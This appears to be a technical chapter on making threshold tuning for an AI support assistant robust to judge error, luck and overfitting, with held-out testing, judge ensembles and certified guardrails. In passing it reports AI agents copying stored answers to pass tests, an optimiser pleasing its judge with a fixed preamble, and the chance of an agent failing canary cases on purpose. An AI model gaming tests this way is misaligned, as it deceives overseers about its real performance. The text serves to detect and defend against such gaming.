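Smolyanskiy and Shock tested the planner with 100 successive versions of the model from each training run. In some runs the landings got much worse late in training, even though the model's predictions on held-out human games kept improving. In one such run, the smoothed average return peaked at +99 and the last ten versions averaged −32. A run with the same data, settings and random seed on a different graphics card peaked at +168 and ended at +158. In a set of eight runs, five collapsed.

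A crash loses 100 points, but for a recorded crash 25 steps ahead, the models predicted a reward of only −7 to −10. A planner could exploit this error, because plans that ended in a crash scored far better than they should have.

This error does not explain the collapses, because it appeared in the healthy runs as well. Smolyanskiy and Shock also compared the model's predicted returns for the planner's actions and the human players' actions. If the planner had increasingly exploited the model's errors in the failing runs, its predicted advantage over the human players should have grown there, but it stayed between 59 and 64 points in every run they checked. Only the worst collapse showed signs of this exploitation. Near the ground, the predicted return doubled while the real return fell to −17. None of 108 summary measures from the models and the recorded games reliably predicted which runs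 would fail. An earlier version of the paper claimed that one did, but Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew the claim after testing more runs.

The planner also had many more options than a threshold search. With four possible actions at each of 25 steps, it could choose among about 10¹⁵ sequences, and it chose again at every moment of the game.

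## Making the search less sensitive to judge error

The support company can't remove every error from its judge, but it can change the search so that the remaining errors do less harm. Here, tuning is *robust* if a change in the episodes or the judge lowers the true value of the returned setting only slightly. Suppose the company had logged a different 400 requests, or picked another judge that it had equal reason to trust. If the search then returned θ̂, the difference V(θ*) − V(θ̂) should still be small.

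Robustness depends on how well the chosen thresholds serve customers. If one judge leads to (0.25, 0.60) and another to (0.30, 0.65), the difference does no harm if both settings serve customers equally well. A stable result isn't enough, because a search can return the same bad setting every time.

### Ranking settings by a lower bound

One remedy is to rank candidates by a *lower confidence bound*, as Saito and Nomura did with reweighted logs. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the basic rule for choosing among actions, in which the penalty for uncertainty about an action shrinks as the log contains more observations of it.

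In the company's complete table, all the scores have about the same standard error, so subtracting a multiple of it hardly changes the ranking. A lower bound on the gain over the old setting is more useful, because requests that both settings treat the same way add nothing to the difference. Suppose setting A changes the action on 100 requests and gains 0.020, while B changes it on 20 and gains 0.014. If the score differences on the changed requests have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard errors of the gains are 0.0125 for A and 0.0056 for B. Subtracting one standard error gives 0.0075 for A and 0.0084 for B, so B ranks higher.

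Searching over many candidates weakens the guarantee from such a bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) subtracts three standard deviations from the predicted return of each action. For one action fixed in advance, the true expected return exceeds the bound with 99.87% probability, if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. But the search compares several hundred actions and takes the one with the highest bound, so the 99.87% does not apply to the chosen action. With 300 candidates, the chance that at least one bound is too high could reach 40%. To cover all 80,601 threshold settings with 95% confidence, the company would have to subtract about 4.85 standard errors, which would eliminate both gains above.

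Heymann and Sakhi (2025), in *Non-Linear Counterfactual Aggregate Optimization*, build the caution into the objective. They maximise the chance that a new policy's total reward in a live test will reach a chosen bar. They estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that total from a reweighted log, treat the total as normally distributed, and follow the slope of

P(total ≥ bar) = Φ((μ − bar) / σ),

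where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When the bar is below μ, a smaller σ raises this probability. When the bar is above μ, a larger σ raises it. Applied to the two settings above, the chance of any gain at all is about 95% for A and 99% for B, so B wins. The chance of a gain of at least 0.02 is 50% for A and 14% for B, so A wins. An ambitious bar therefore rewards risk, and Heymann and Sakhi warn that their method can fail dramatically if the bar is extremely high.

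Their experiment had 1,000 possible actions, 1,000 records and rewards of 0 or 1. Plain reweighting chose a policy worse than the logging policy in 31 of 100 runs. The policies tuned to beat the logging policy by 10%, 20% or 30% were never worse than it, and 91–93% of them improved on it by more than 20%. An existing cautious estimator produced improvements of that size in 88% of runs, so the choice of cautious method mattered much less than using one. The logged rewards were what the researchers wanted to raise, so the experiment tests protection against luck but not against a wrong judge.

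Luck and judge error need different penalties. The judge described earlier overrates immediate answers at confidences between 0.45 and 0.70, scoring them 0.65 when they are worth 0.30, but correctly scores clarifying questions 0.60. With 10,000 requests, the worse setting's misleading gain of 0.0125 has a standard error of 0.0025, so that setting still leads by 0.005 after the company subtracts three standard errors.

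The penalty has to reflect how little the company knows about the judge. The company might allow for a judge error of 0.03 on clarifying questions if people have checked many of them, and 0.10 on immediate answers if nobody has checked any at these confidences. The bounds are then 0.57 for asking and 0.55 for answering, which correctly ranks asking first. But the 0.10 is a guess, and an allowance of 0.07 would still have ranked answering first.

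Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate this kind of uncertainty automatically for best-of-N selection. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then subtract a multiple of the network's error from the reward. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so the deduction is larger for them.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best N but only 71.5% at N = 512. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 to 81.1%. The result depended heavily on the penalty's weight. In a separate comparison, a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5% and a weight of 0.8 gave 81.0%. Yu and colleagues could compare weights because every GSM8K problem, unlike the support company's requests, has a known answer.

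Ignoring the reward model and picking the most ordinary answer gave 80.3%, almost as high as the combination's score. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, the most ordinary answer was right 22.1% of the time and the combination 11.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from relying less on a poor reward model. The method may also not solve the support company's problem, because the overrated answers are fluent and look ordinary.

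### Limiting distance and rounds

The company can also limit how far a new setting is from the old one, θ₀. For thresholds, a natural measure of distance is d, the share of logged requests for which the two settings lead to different actions. The search can discard any draw whose d exceeds a cap before it picks the elites.

This gives a simple guarantee. Let e be the most that switching actions can raise the judge's error on any request. Leaving luck aside, a search that never returns a setting scoring below the old one satisfies

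V(θ₀) − V(θ̂) ≤ G(θ̂) − G(θ₀) ≤ d × e.

In the example, e is 0.35, so with a cap of 10%, the loss can't exceed 0.035. If confidences are evenly spread, the search can lower b from 0.70 only to 0.60, and the true loss is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 instead of 0.075. The cap restricts good changes just as much. If the answers really were worth 0.65, the cap would cut the company's gain from 0.0125 to 0.005.

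When the company checks a new policy by reweighting its log, the reliability of the check also depends on how far the policy is from the logging policy. In *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*, Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020) penalise the variance of the estimate during training. They then reject the final estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the log, and otherwise test whether the new policy beats the logging policy. In a simulation with 2,000 policies close to the logging policy, this procedure with the self-normalised estimate approved none of the policies that were worse than the logging policy and rejected only 10 that were better. A much higher cutoff rejected more good policies. The 1% rule suits larger logs than the company's, since 1% of the company's log is only four requests.

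Stopping the search early limits selection pressure. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) find that, under their conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger, for example as n grows in best-of-n. It may only rise, only fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise.

In the second case there is an ideal point to stop, but the company can't find it from measured scores. Khalaf and colleagues find it with a tuning method that needs true rewards for a sample of outputs. The support company could have people score a sample of outcomes after every round and stop when the average of those scores falls. Noise in that average could make the company stop at the wrong time. Also, Khalaf and colleagues prove their result for methods that choose among sampled outputs, not for a cross-entropy search over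 settings.

The threshold example belongs to the fourth case. True value keeps falling as b drops from 0.70 towards 0.45, so stopping after two rounds instead of ten only reduces the loss. Early stopping is useful when the judge assesses large differences between settings correctly but small ones incorrectly.

Limits of this kind still need tuning. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a form of best-of-N whose performance no longer falls as N grows. It does about as well as ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N, but the user has to choose a regularisation parameter instead of N. Yu and colleagues argue that limits on overall distance are too conservative in practice, because they penalise every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

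If the company improves its judge after a first search, it also has to decide where the next search should start. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four cycles of collecting preferences on the current language model's answers, training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against that reward model. The preferences came from a larger reward model instead of people. Training the reward model on the preferences from all cycles worked best, and the gains shrank after the third cycle.

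Restarting each cycle from the original language model was the most reliable choice, although it limited how far the model could improve. When each cycle continued from the last optimised model, the model did not recover from earlier overoptimisation. The support company loses much less by restarting, because its policy has only two thresholds and a new search with a wide starting distribution can reach any setting the previous search could.

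### Combining several judges

A second judge may not share the first one's mistakes. Suppose it gives the contested immediate answers 0.35 and the clarifying questions 0.58:

| What the assistant does | First judge | Second judge | Mean | Minimum | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Asks a clarifying question | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

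Both the minimum and the mean restore the right order. If the second judge had scored the answers 0.55, the mean would have ranked answering above asking (0.60 against 0.59), while the minimum would still have ranked asking higher (0.58 against 0.55). *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one judge does not overestimate the true reward.

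Taking the minimum also lowers scores when the judges are noisy but unbiased. If two such judges make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, their minimum is on average 0.056 too low. With five judges it is 0.116 too low. An action whose outcomes are hard to score will therefore look worse than an equally good one whose outcomes are easy to score.

A *penalised mean* subtracts a multiple of the variance between judges from their average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean all come from one formula:

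cautious score = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β) over the judges),

where r is a judge's score. A large β gives almost the plain mean, and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the possible scores follow a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which is the penalised mean.

With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives the contested answers 0.41, between the minimum and the mean. The penalised mean gives 0.50 − 0.045/0.2 = 0.275, which is lower than either judge's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the judges' actual scores could justify such a low figure. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few judges. With five, the typical relative error is 71%. They still recommend the penalised mean as the default for small panels, because the finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. Their paper is purely theoretical.

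None of these rules helps if the judges share an error. If the second judge had given the contested answers 0.64, the minimum would be 0.64, the variance would be almost zero, and the search would still lower b. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a shared part c and an individual part u. For J judges with equal variances and independent parts,

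variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If half the variance is shared, even an unlimited panel reduces the typical error by only 29%. Disagreement between judges depends on u alone, so close agreement doesn't prove that c is small. Two judges might score an answer 0.65 and 0.64 because it is worth about 0.65, or because it is worth 0.30 and both overrate it. Afrin and Shihab prove that distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

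When the search picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, the winner's average overestimate is at most √(2v ln K), apart from any error common to all the candidates, where v describes the spread of the panel's average error. Halving v keeps this bound the same when the number of candidates rises from 32 to 1,024.

The shared part can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference for each of 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes nine votes worth

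9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two further sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli found similar correlations with other prompts, at another temperature and on a task that compared pairs of answers. The panels only voted on fixed items, so the study does not measure what a search would do to them.

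Afrin and Shihab tested selection by having a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems and using up to five reward models as judges to choose among them. Panels of five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. With all five judges, the plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 of the 120 problems, and the minimum and the penalised mean each did so for 13, a difference too small to show which rule is best. The language model was also weak, solving only 3% of the problems per attempt.

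In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive cycles brought no significant gain over using the latest one. Both the mean and the minimum improved when the reward models grew from 70 to 160 million parameters. For the support company, adding a judge that works in a different way would probably help more than adding several similar ones. For instance, the company could check whether the customer's account shows the promised refund instead of having another language model judge whether the answer sounds helpful.

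### Constraints that the judge cannot change

Some quantities can be calculated without a judge. The share of requests passed to staff is the share with confidence below a, and the company can work out the cost of a setting from the price of each action. A *hard constraint* excludes every setting that breaks a limit on such a quantity, however well it scores. A penalty subtracted from S is weaker, because judge error can outweigh it. If a setting loses 0.04 for breaking the limit but the judge overrates it by 0.05, the error more than cancels the penalty.

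In a cross-entropy search, only settings within the limits should enter the elite set. If an early round has too few of them, the search can fill the remaining places with the settings that break the limits least.

A constraint protects the company only if it stops the search from moving in the direction the judge's error pushes it. Immediate answers are cheap, so a limit on cost doesn't stop the search from lowering b, and a tight limit could force b down. A rule that at least 60% of requests must go to a person or get a clarifying question would keep b at 0.60 or higher if confidences are evenly spread. That would limit the loss to 0.03, as the cap on distance did.

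Limits also need a margin. If a setting passes on 30% of the 400 logged requests, the standard error of that share is 2.3 percentage points. If the limit is also 30%, the setting will exceed it on future requests about half the time. To stay within 30% with 95% confidence, the company should limit the logged share to about 26%.

Constraints can also protect groups that the average hides. Imagine that 360 of the requests are in English and 40 are in Spanish, and that the judge is right about all of them:

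| | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| English requests | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Spanish requests | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average over the log | 0.745 | 0.752 |

The search selects the new setting, although it serves Spanish speakers far worse. The new setting would also do worse overall if the Spanish share grew to 30%, averaging 0.696 against the old setting's 0.735. The company can require that no group's score fall by more than, say, 0.03. But with 40 requests, a group's average has a standard error of about 0.06, so the company may need to collect more Spanish requests to enforce the rule. Unlike a limit on cost, this rule also relies on the judge, which may be less accurate in Spanish.

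### Broad regions and perturbation tests

Two settings with similar scores can have neighbours that score differently. One setting might score 0.772 while settings within 0.03 of it on each threshold average 0.761. Another might score 0.768 while its neighbours average 0.767. The second is the better choice. Moving a threshold by 0.03 affects only about 12 of the 400 requests, so a sharp peak usually depends on a few requests that happened to score well.

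A broad region also protects against changes in the assistant. If an update raises every confidence value by 0.02, the effect is the same as lowering both thresholds by 0.02, which reduces performance only slightly in a broad region.

The company can build this preference into the search by scoring each draw as the average score of, say, ten slightly shifted copies. That takes ten times as many table lookups, which is still fast. But the search will also avoid a good setting that lies next to a real threshold, such as a confidence level below which answers suddenly become unreliable.

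A broad region of high scores does little to rule out systematic judge error. The overrated answers in the example span confidences from 0.45 to 0.70, so the measured score rises steadily as b falls, without a suspicious narrow peak. The company therefore needs to vary the episodes and the judge as well as the thresholds.

To vary the episodes, it can draw 400 requests from the log with replacement, rerun the search, and repeat this 200 times. With a stored table, that takes perhaps 15 minutes. It should then score all 200 winners on the full log. If their thresholds vary widely but their scores stay within 0.005 of the original winner's, the exact thresholds don't matter much. If many winners score 0.03 lower, the search depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the log. However, resampling cannot reveal the judge's errors, because every resample contains the same ones.

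To check whether the result depends on the judge, the company can score all 1,200 outcomes again with a different prompt or model. It then tunes the thresholds with one judge and scores the result with the other. If tuning with the first judge gives b = 0.45, the second judge from the earlier table will score that setting 0.25 × (0.58 − 0.35) = 0.0575 below the old one. The disagreement shows the company which requests need human labels. Changing only the prompt is a weaker test, because the same model may repeat its mistakes.

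### When caution costs more than it saves

Each of these changes can also reject real improvements, so whether to use one depends on how much the company stands to gain or lose. Lowering b to 0.45 gains 0.0125 if the judge is right about the contested answers and loses 0.075 if the judge is wrong. The company should therefore keep the old threshold unless it is more than 86% sure that the judge is right.

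For another change, the stakes might be reversed, with a possible gain of 0.03 and a possible loss of 0.004. The company should accept that change if it is more than 12% sure of the gain. With a penalty based only on uncertainty, it might reject both changes.

Caution does the most harm when the old policy is poor. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that greedy, optimistic and pessimistic rules for choosing among logged actions all have optimal worst-case guarantees, and that each can do best in particular cases. Optimism may do better if the logging policy rarely took the good actions, because those are then the most uncertain. This applies to a company whose old thresholds were too conservative.

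Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, go further and claim that training a language model more conservatively offline made it exploit its reward model more later. The evidence is too weak to rely on. They compared only three levels of conservatism, and three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. They also interpret negative gaps between measured and true reward as overestimates, although by their definition these would be underestimates.

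The company can often reduce the uncertainty instead of penalising it. If people score both an immediate answer and a clarifying question for 50 of the contested requests, and the differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference has a standard error of 0.07. The true difference is 0.30, more than four times the standard error, so the company would almost certainly detect the judge's mistake with 50 pairs of labels.

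## Testing the chosen setting before use

Suppose the search returns a setting whose measured score is 0.04 above that of the old thresholds. Luck may explain part of that gain and judge error another part, and more searching won't show how much. The company can find out by taking six steps in order:

1. Before the search, set aside part of the log, split by time or by customer. Without this step, the company has no new episodes on which overfitting could show.
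2. After the search, freeze the chosen setting, the judge, the replay software and the rule for accepting the setting. This stops the company from adjusting the test to suit the result.
3. Score the old and new settings once on the held-out episodes. A gain that disappears here came from the accidents of the tuning episodes.
4. Have people, or a measure that does not depend on the judge, score a sample of outcomes under both settings. This detects systematic judge error.
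5. Try the new setting on a small random share of live requests. This detects replay errors, such as simulated customers who are more patient than real ones.
6. Monitor the setting after release. This detects later changes in the requests, the customers or the software.

### What held-out episodes can reveal

A random split makes the test too easy if many requests resemble one another. An outage might produce 40 nearly identical complaints in one afternoon. A random split would put some of them in the tuning set and some in the test set, and a setting that happened to suit the outage would look good on both. Splitting by time usually keeps those complaints together and tests the setting on the newest requests, which are probably the most like future ones. If some customers write often, all of a customer's requests belong in the same set.

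The company must also keep the held-out episodes out of everything else it fits, including any predictor that fills in missing scores.

A fair test compares the new and old settings on the same held-out episodes. The new setting will usually score lower there than it did during tuning, because selection bias inflated its tuning score. If it falls from 0.78 to 0.75 while the old setting goes from 0.74 to 0.73, the gain has shrunk from 0.04 to 0.02.

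Testing on held-out episodes cannot reveal the judge's errors if the same judge scores those episodes. In the earlier example, the misleading gain of 0.0125 from lowering b to 0.45 would on average reappear on new requests, because the judge overrates immediate answers there too.

Wahi held out some test cases while a language model rewrote prompts. The system split each large enough test set once into training and held-out cases, with similar pass rates in both parts, and never showed the optimiser the held-out cases. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is a net gain of only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged set could change the result by one case. Both parts were scored by an LLM judge, so the result is no evidence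 against judge error.

Most of Wahi's other holdouts had four to eight cases, so each case accounted for 12 to 25 points of the pass rate. Wahi calls these holdouts a "smoke alarm". The system warns when the training pass rate rises and the held-out rate does not.

### How many episodes the test needs

Let δ be the true gain and σ the standard deviation of the paired differences, meaning the new setting's score minus the old one's on the same request. For a two-sided test at 5% significance with an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the company needs

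n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × σ² / δ²

pairs. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, n is about 785. Halving the gain quadruples the number:

| True gain | Pairs needed when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 197 |
| 0.05 | 785 |
| 0.02 | 4,906 |
| 0.01 | 19,623 |

If the support company holds out 100 of its 400 requests, it has only a 17% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.05. It should either collect more requests before tuning or accept that the test will reveal only large differences.

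Candidates with similar performance are hard to separate even with a large test set. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) compared the ten leading entries in a photo-quality competition on 8,400 images that had played no part in choosing those ten. They used a paired test, which is much more sensitive than an unpaired one when the entries make similar mistakes. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found the top entry significantly better than only two of the other nine.

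The support company can label fewer requests because two settings often treat most requests the same way. If they differ on a quarter of requests, an average gain of 0.05 across all requests comes from an average gain of 0.20 on that quarter. If the gains there have a standard deviation of 0.5, people need to label only about 50 pairs, drawn at random from the requests the settings treat differently.

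### Human labels and the live trial

The people who score the outcomes should not know which setting produced which one, and they should see the two in random order.

The settings may still differ even if the test finds no significant difference. If people label 100 pairs from the requests on which the settings disagree and find an average difference of zero, the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.10. If those requests are a quarter of the total, the 95% interval for the overall effect runs from about −0.025 to +0.025. The company should decide before the test how large a loss it could tolerate, and accept the setting only if the interval rules out a larger loss.

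In step 4, people still score replayed outcomes, some of which may come from a simulator. Only a live trial shows how real customers respond. It can also measure outcomes that no replay contains, such as whether the customer writes again about the same problem within a week.

A live trial needs more cases, because each request gets only one of the two settings. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, detecting a gain of 0.05 takes about 1,005 requests per group. The company can reduce this number by assigning customers to a setting at random but comparing only the requests on which the settings disagree. The software can identify these requests in both groups by working out both actions before it takes one. If the settings disagree on a quarter of requests, the gain on those requests is 0.20, and about 63 of them per group are enough. With groups of equal size, that takes about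 500 incoming requests in total.

The trial should last at least a full week, since weekend requests may differ from weekday ones, and it should have a stopping rule for harm. A small trial can fail to show that the new setting lengthens staff queues, because a setting that handles only 5% of traffic barely changes them. The company can raise the share of traffic in stages and check waiting times at each stage.

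### Reading the results together

Each entry in this table compares the new setting with the old one. "Flat" means the interval around the difference is narrow and includes zero.

| Tuning score | Held-out score, same judge | Human score | Live result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Up | The gain is real |
| Up | Flat or down | Not yet measured | Not yet measured | The search fitted the tuning episodes, or newer requests differ from older ones |
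| Up | Up | Flat | Not yet measured | Judge error accounts for the gain |
| Up | Up | Down | Not yet measured | The judge rewards something that makes outcomes worse |
| Up | Up | Up | Flat or down | Replay was wrong, or the setting has side effects such as longer queues |
| Up | Up | Up | Up, then down | Customers, requests or software have changed |

The third pattern would have exposed the fixed preamble with which Wahi's optimiser pleased its judge.

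A perfect score needs a separate check. Wahi's test sets include *canary cases*, which an agent can pass only by cheating. The first arose by accident, when the expected answer for one contract treated an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. It revealed that the agents were copying stored answers. Wahi has since planted such cases deliberately, and a score of 100% triggers an audit.

Canary cases detect a leak without anyone having to guess how it happened, though an agent could evade them by failing on purpose. The company could adapt the idea to its judge by adding a few outcomes that people know to be bad, such as a reply to the wrong customer, and stopping the test if the judge passes them. This would catch a broken judge or a faulty default score, but not a subtle bias.

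### Repeated looks at the same episodes

The held-out episodes gradually turn into tuning episodes if the company keeps adjusting the search and retesting on them after a setting fails, because each result influences the next setting. The same happens if the company checks the held-out score after every round to decide when to stop.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 20,000 artificial records. Each had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no rule could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst split the records evenly into a training set and a holdout. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and exceeded a minimum size, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both halves.

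Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, stands between the analyst and the holdout. For each candidate, it works as follows:

1. Compare the candidate's average score on the tuning data with its average on the holdout.
2. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, return the tuning score.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout score with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
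4. Stop answering once the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is about 0.04. If a setting scores 0.78 in tuning and 0.77 on the holdout, the company receives the answer 0.78 and learns only that the two scores are close. If the holdout score is 0.70, the answer might be 0.707, and the company uses up part of its budget. The noise prevents the company from learning much about any one episode from the answers.

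In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In theory, the number of candidates it can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, if few of them overfit. But with its stated constants, the formal guarantee requires about 4.1 million held-out episodes to check ten settings to within 0.05 with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and they used looser ones in their experiment.

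Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is for competitions in which only the best score so far matters. It releases a new score only if an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A version that needs no tuning uses one standard error of the paired difference as the margin. If the company's best held-out score is 0.760 and the standard error is 0.0125, the Ladder reports 0.760 for a setting that scores 0.765, and 0.780 for one that scores 0.780.

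An ordinary leaderboard, which reports every score, is easy to exploit. An entrant can submit random answers to yes-or-no questions, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden labels and 400 submissions, the vote would score roughly 57%. The error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of labels. The Ladder's maximum error grows only with (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

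On 1,785 real submissions to the photo-quality competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, and there had been little overfitting to prevent. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often limited partly because people who check only whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best already behave much like the Ladder.

The protection weakens if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Three teams at the support company should therefore share one Ladder rather than each run their own on the same held-out requests.

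With only a few hundred held-out episodes, the company is better off querying the holdout only a few times and getting little information back each time. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a holdout that returns only pass or fail. Dwork and colleagues explain that limiting the output helps because k binary results can lead the analyst to at most 2ᵏ different next steps, so the chance of being misled grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ.

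The company can do better still by stopping as soon as a setting passes. The only possible history before each new test is then that every earlier setting failed. If the company plans at most five tests and runs each at 1% significance, the chance of wrongly accepting any setting is at most 5%. To keep 80% power in the example above, it needs 1,168 pairs instead of 785. The 5% limit depends on nobody looking at the scores or at which episodes went badly, because that would reveal much more than pass or fail.

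### Fresh seeds in the RoboEval challenge

New episodes are safer than reused ones for testing a chosen setting, and a simulator can produce as many as needed. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the rules and winning entry of one example, the RoboEval robotics challenge. Entrants control a simulated two-armed robot in eight tasks, and a number called a seed determines where the objects start. The leaderboard uses 50 published seeds per task. The rules forbid tuning on these seeds, and the organisers rerun the leading entries on unpublished seeds before awarding prizes.

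Larchenko adopted a tuning option only if it won on one set of random seeds and then won again on fresh seeds that had not been used to choose it. He was comparing dozens of candidates whose scores differed by about 0.005, so the best option on one set of seeds was often just the luckiest. The final policy scored 0.990 on 500 of his own held-out seeds per task, 0.987 on the published seeds and 0.988 on the organisers' 1,000 unpublished seeds per task.

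The larger test also separated entries that had looked equal:

| Final place | 50 published seeds per task | 1,000 unpublished seeds per task |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Second | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| Third | 0.987 | 0.978 |

Larchenko reports that a single run on 50 seeds varies by about 0.005, which is more than the gaps in the first column. The organisers found that every difference between the three entries was statistically significant on the unpublished seeds. BEHAVIOR, another robotics challenge, also holds back some test cases. Its *Evaluation and Rules* lists 20 public test instances and 20 hidden ones, and the final ranking in BEHAVIOR (2026) depends on the hidden ones.

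Testing the chosen setting on new seeds does not correct a flaw in the scoring rule. In about one in five seeds of RoboEval's box-packing task, the robot touches a cabinet while the simulator resets, before the policy acts, and the score penalizes the policy for this. The unpublished seeds use the same scoring rule.

The support company can't generate real customers, but it receives new requests every week. If it can replay the requests that arrive after it freezes the setting, it can use those for the test in place of fresh seeds.

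### Certifying a limit on failures

A good average can hide rare but serious errors, so the company may also want a guarantee that such errors stay below a limit. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a filter that blocks attacks on AI systems. The policy here is a language model that decides whether to block or allow each message. The researchers tune only its instructions, and they use known labels in place of the judge. They aim to allow as many harmless messages as possible while missing no more than a chosen share α of the attacks.

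Their simpler method, CPS, separates the search from the test:

1. Write 20 candidate prompts using only the training data.
2. Count the attacks that each prompt misses on separate, labelled certification data.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit on each prompt's true miss rate, allowing for the fact that there are 20 candidates.
4. Discard every prompt whose limit exceeds α.
5. Of the rest, choose the one that allows the most harmless messages.

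Jawad and colleagues accept a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, so each of the 20 limits is allowed a 0.5% chance of being too low. To be certified at α = 10%, a prompt can miss at most 67 of the 903 certification attacks (7.4%) in their largest prompt-injection set, and at most five of the 149 (3.4%) in a smaller set.

With at least 90% probability, every certified prompt then has a true miss rate of at most α, so the company can choose any of them and keep the guarantee. The guarantee about harmless messages is weaker. With 897 harmless examples, the chosen prompt's pass rate is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's, with a further 10% chance that this bound fails.

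CPS cannot help if none of its candidates is safe enough. A second method, CRISP, rewrites prompts over up to 20 rounds based on their certificates. It uses the certification attacks only through a version of the reusable holdout, to keep the guarantee valid. CRISP never tests a prompt on the holdout if the prompt appears too risky on the training data, and the search stops when its budget runs out. It does not use the harmless certification examples until the final choice.

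In the prompt-injection experiments, CPS found no certifiable prompt in four of 12 cases, while CRISP found one in all 12. Every certified prompt met its target on separate test data. On one set with α = 20%, CRISP's prompt missed 14% of attacks and allowed 85% of harmless messages, while a prompt from an ordinary optimiser missed 40% and allowed 95%. When Jawad and colleagues repeated the process on 50 random splits, CRISP certified a prompt at α = 20% in 49 of them, and all 49 met the target. These prompts missed only 9% of attacks on average, so the method was more cautious than it needed to be.

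The guarantee assumes that the certification examples are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. A new mix of attacks, a different user population or an updated language model can invalidate the guarantee. It also does not cover attackers who keep trying, although in a small test with 30 attacks, each in up to 100 variants, a CRISP prompt tuned for α = 10% let through at most 7%.

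The support company could apply the same kind of limit to serious mistakes in immediate answers. If people check 100 random answers under a setting fixed in advance and find no serious mistake, the true rate is below 3.0% with 95% confidence. If the company checks 20 candidate settings this way, the limit for each rises to 5.8%.

### Monitoring after release

Jawad and colleagues warn that a certificate does not replace monitoring. The company can start by tracking the share of requests that the assistant answers, asks about or passes on. With 1,000 requests a week, a share of 30% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so a jump to 40% would be clear within a week. It could mean that a software update has shifted the assistant's confidence values while the thresholds have stayed the same.

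Action shares do not show whether outcomes have become worse, so the company also needs people to score a random sample of live outcomes. Fifty labels a week give an average with a standard error of about 0.057, which is too large to detect a small decline. Pooling four weeks of labels halves the standard error. Keeping a small random group of customers on the old setting helps to explain a fall in scores. If scores fall equally in both groups, harder requests are a more likely cause than the new thresholds.

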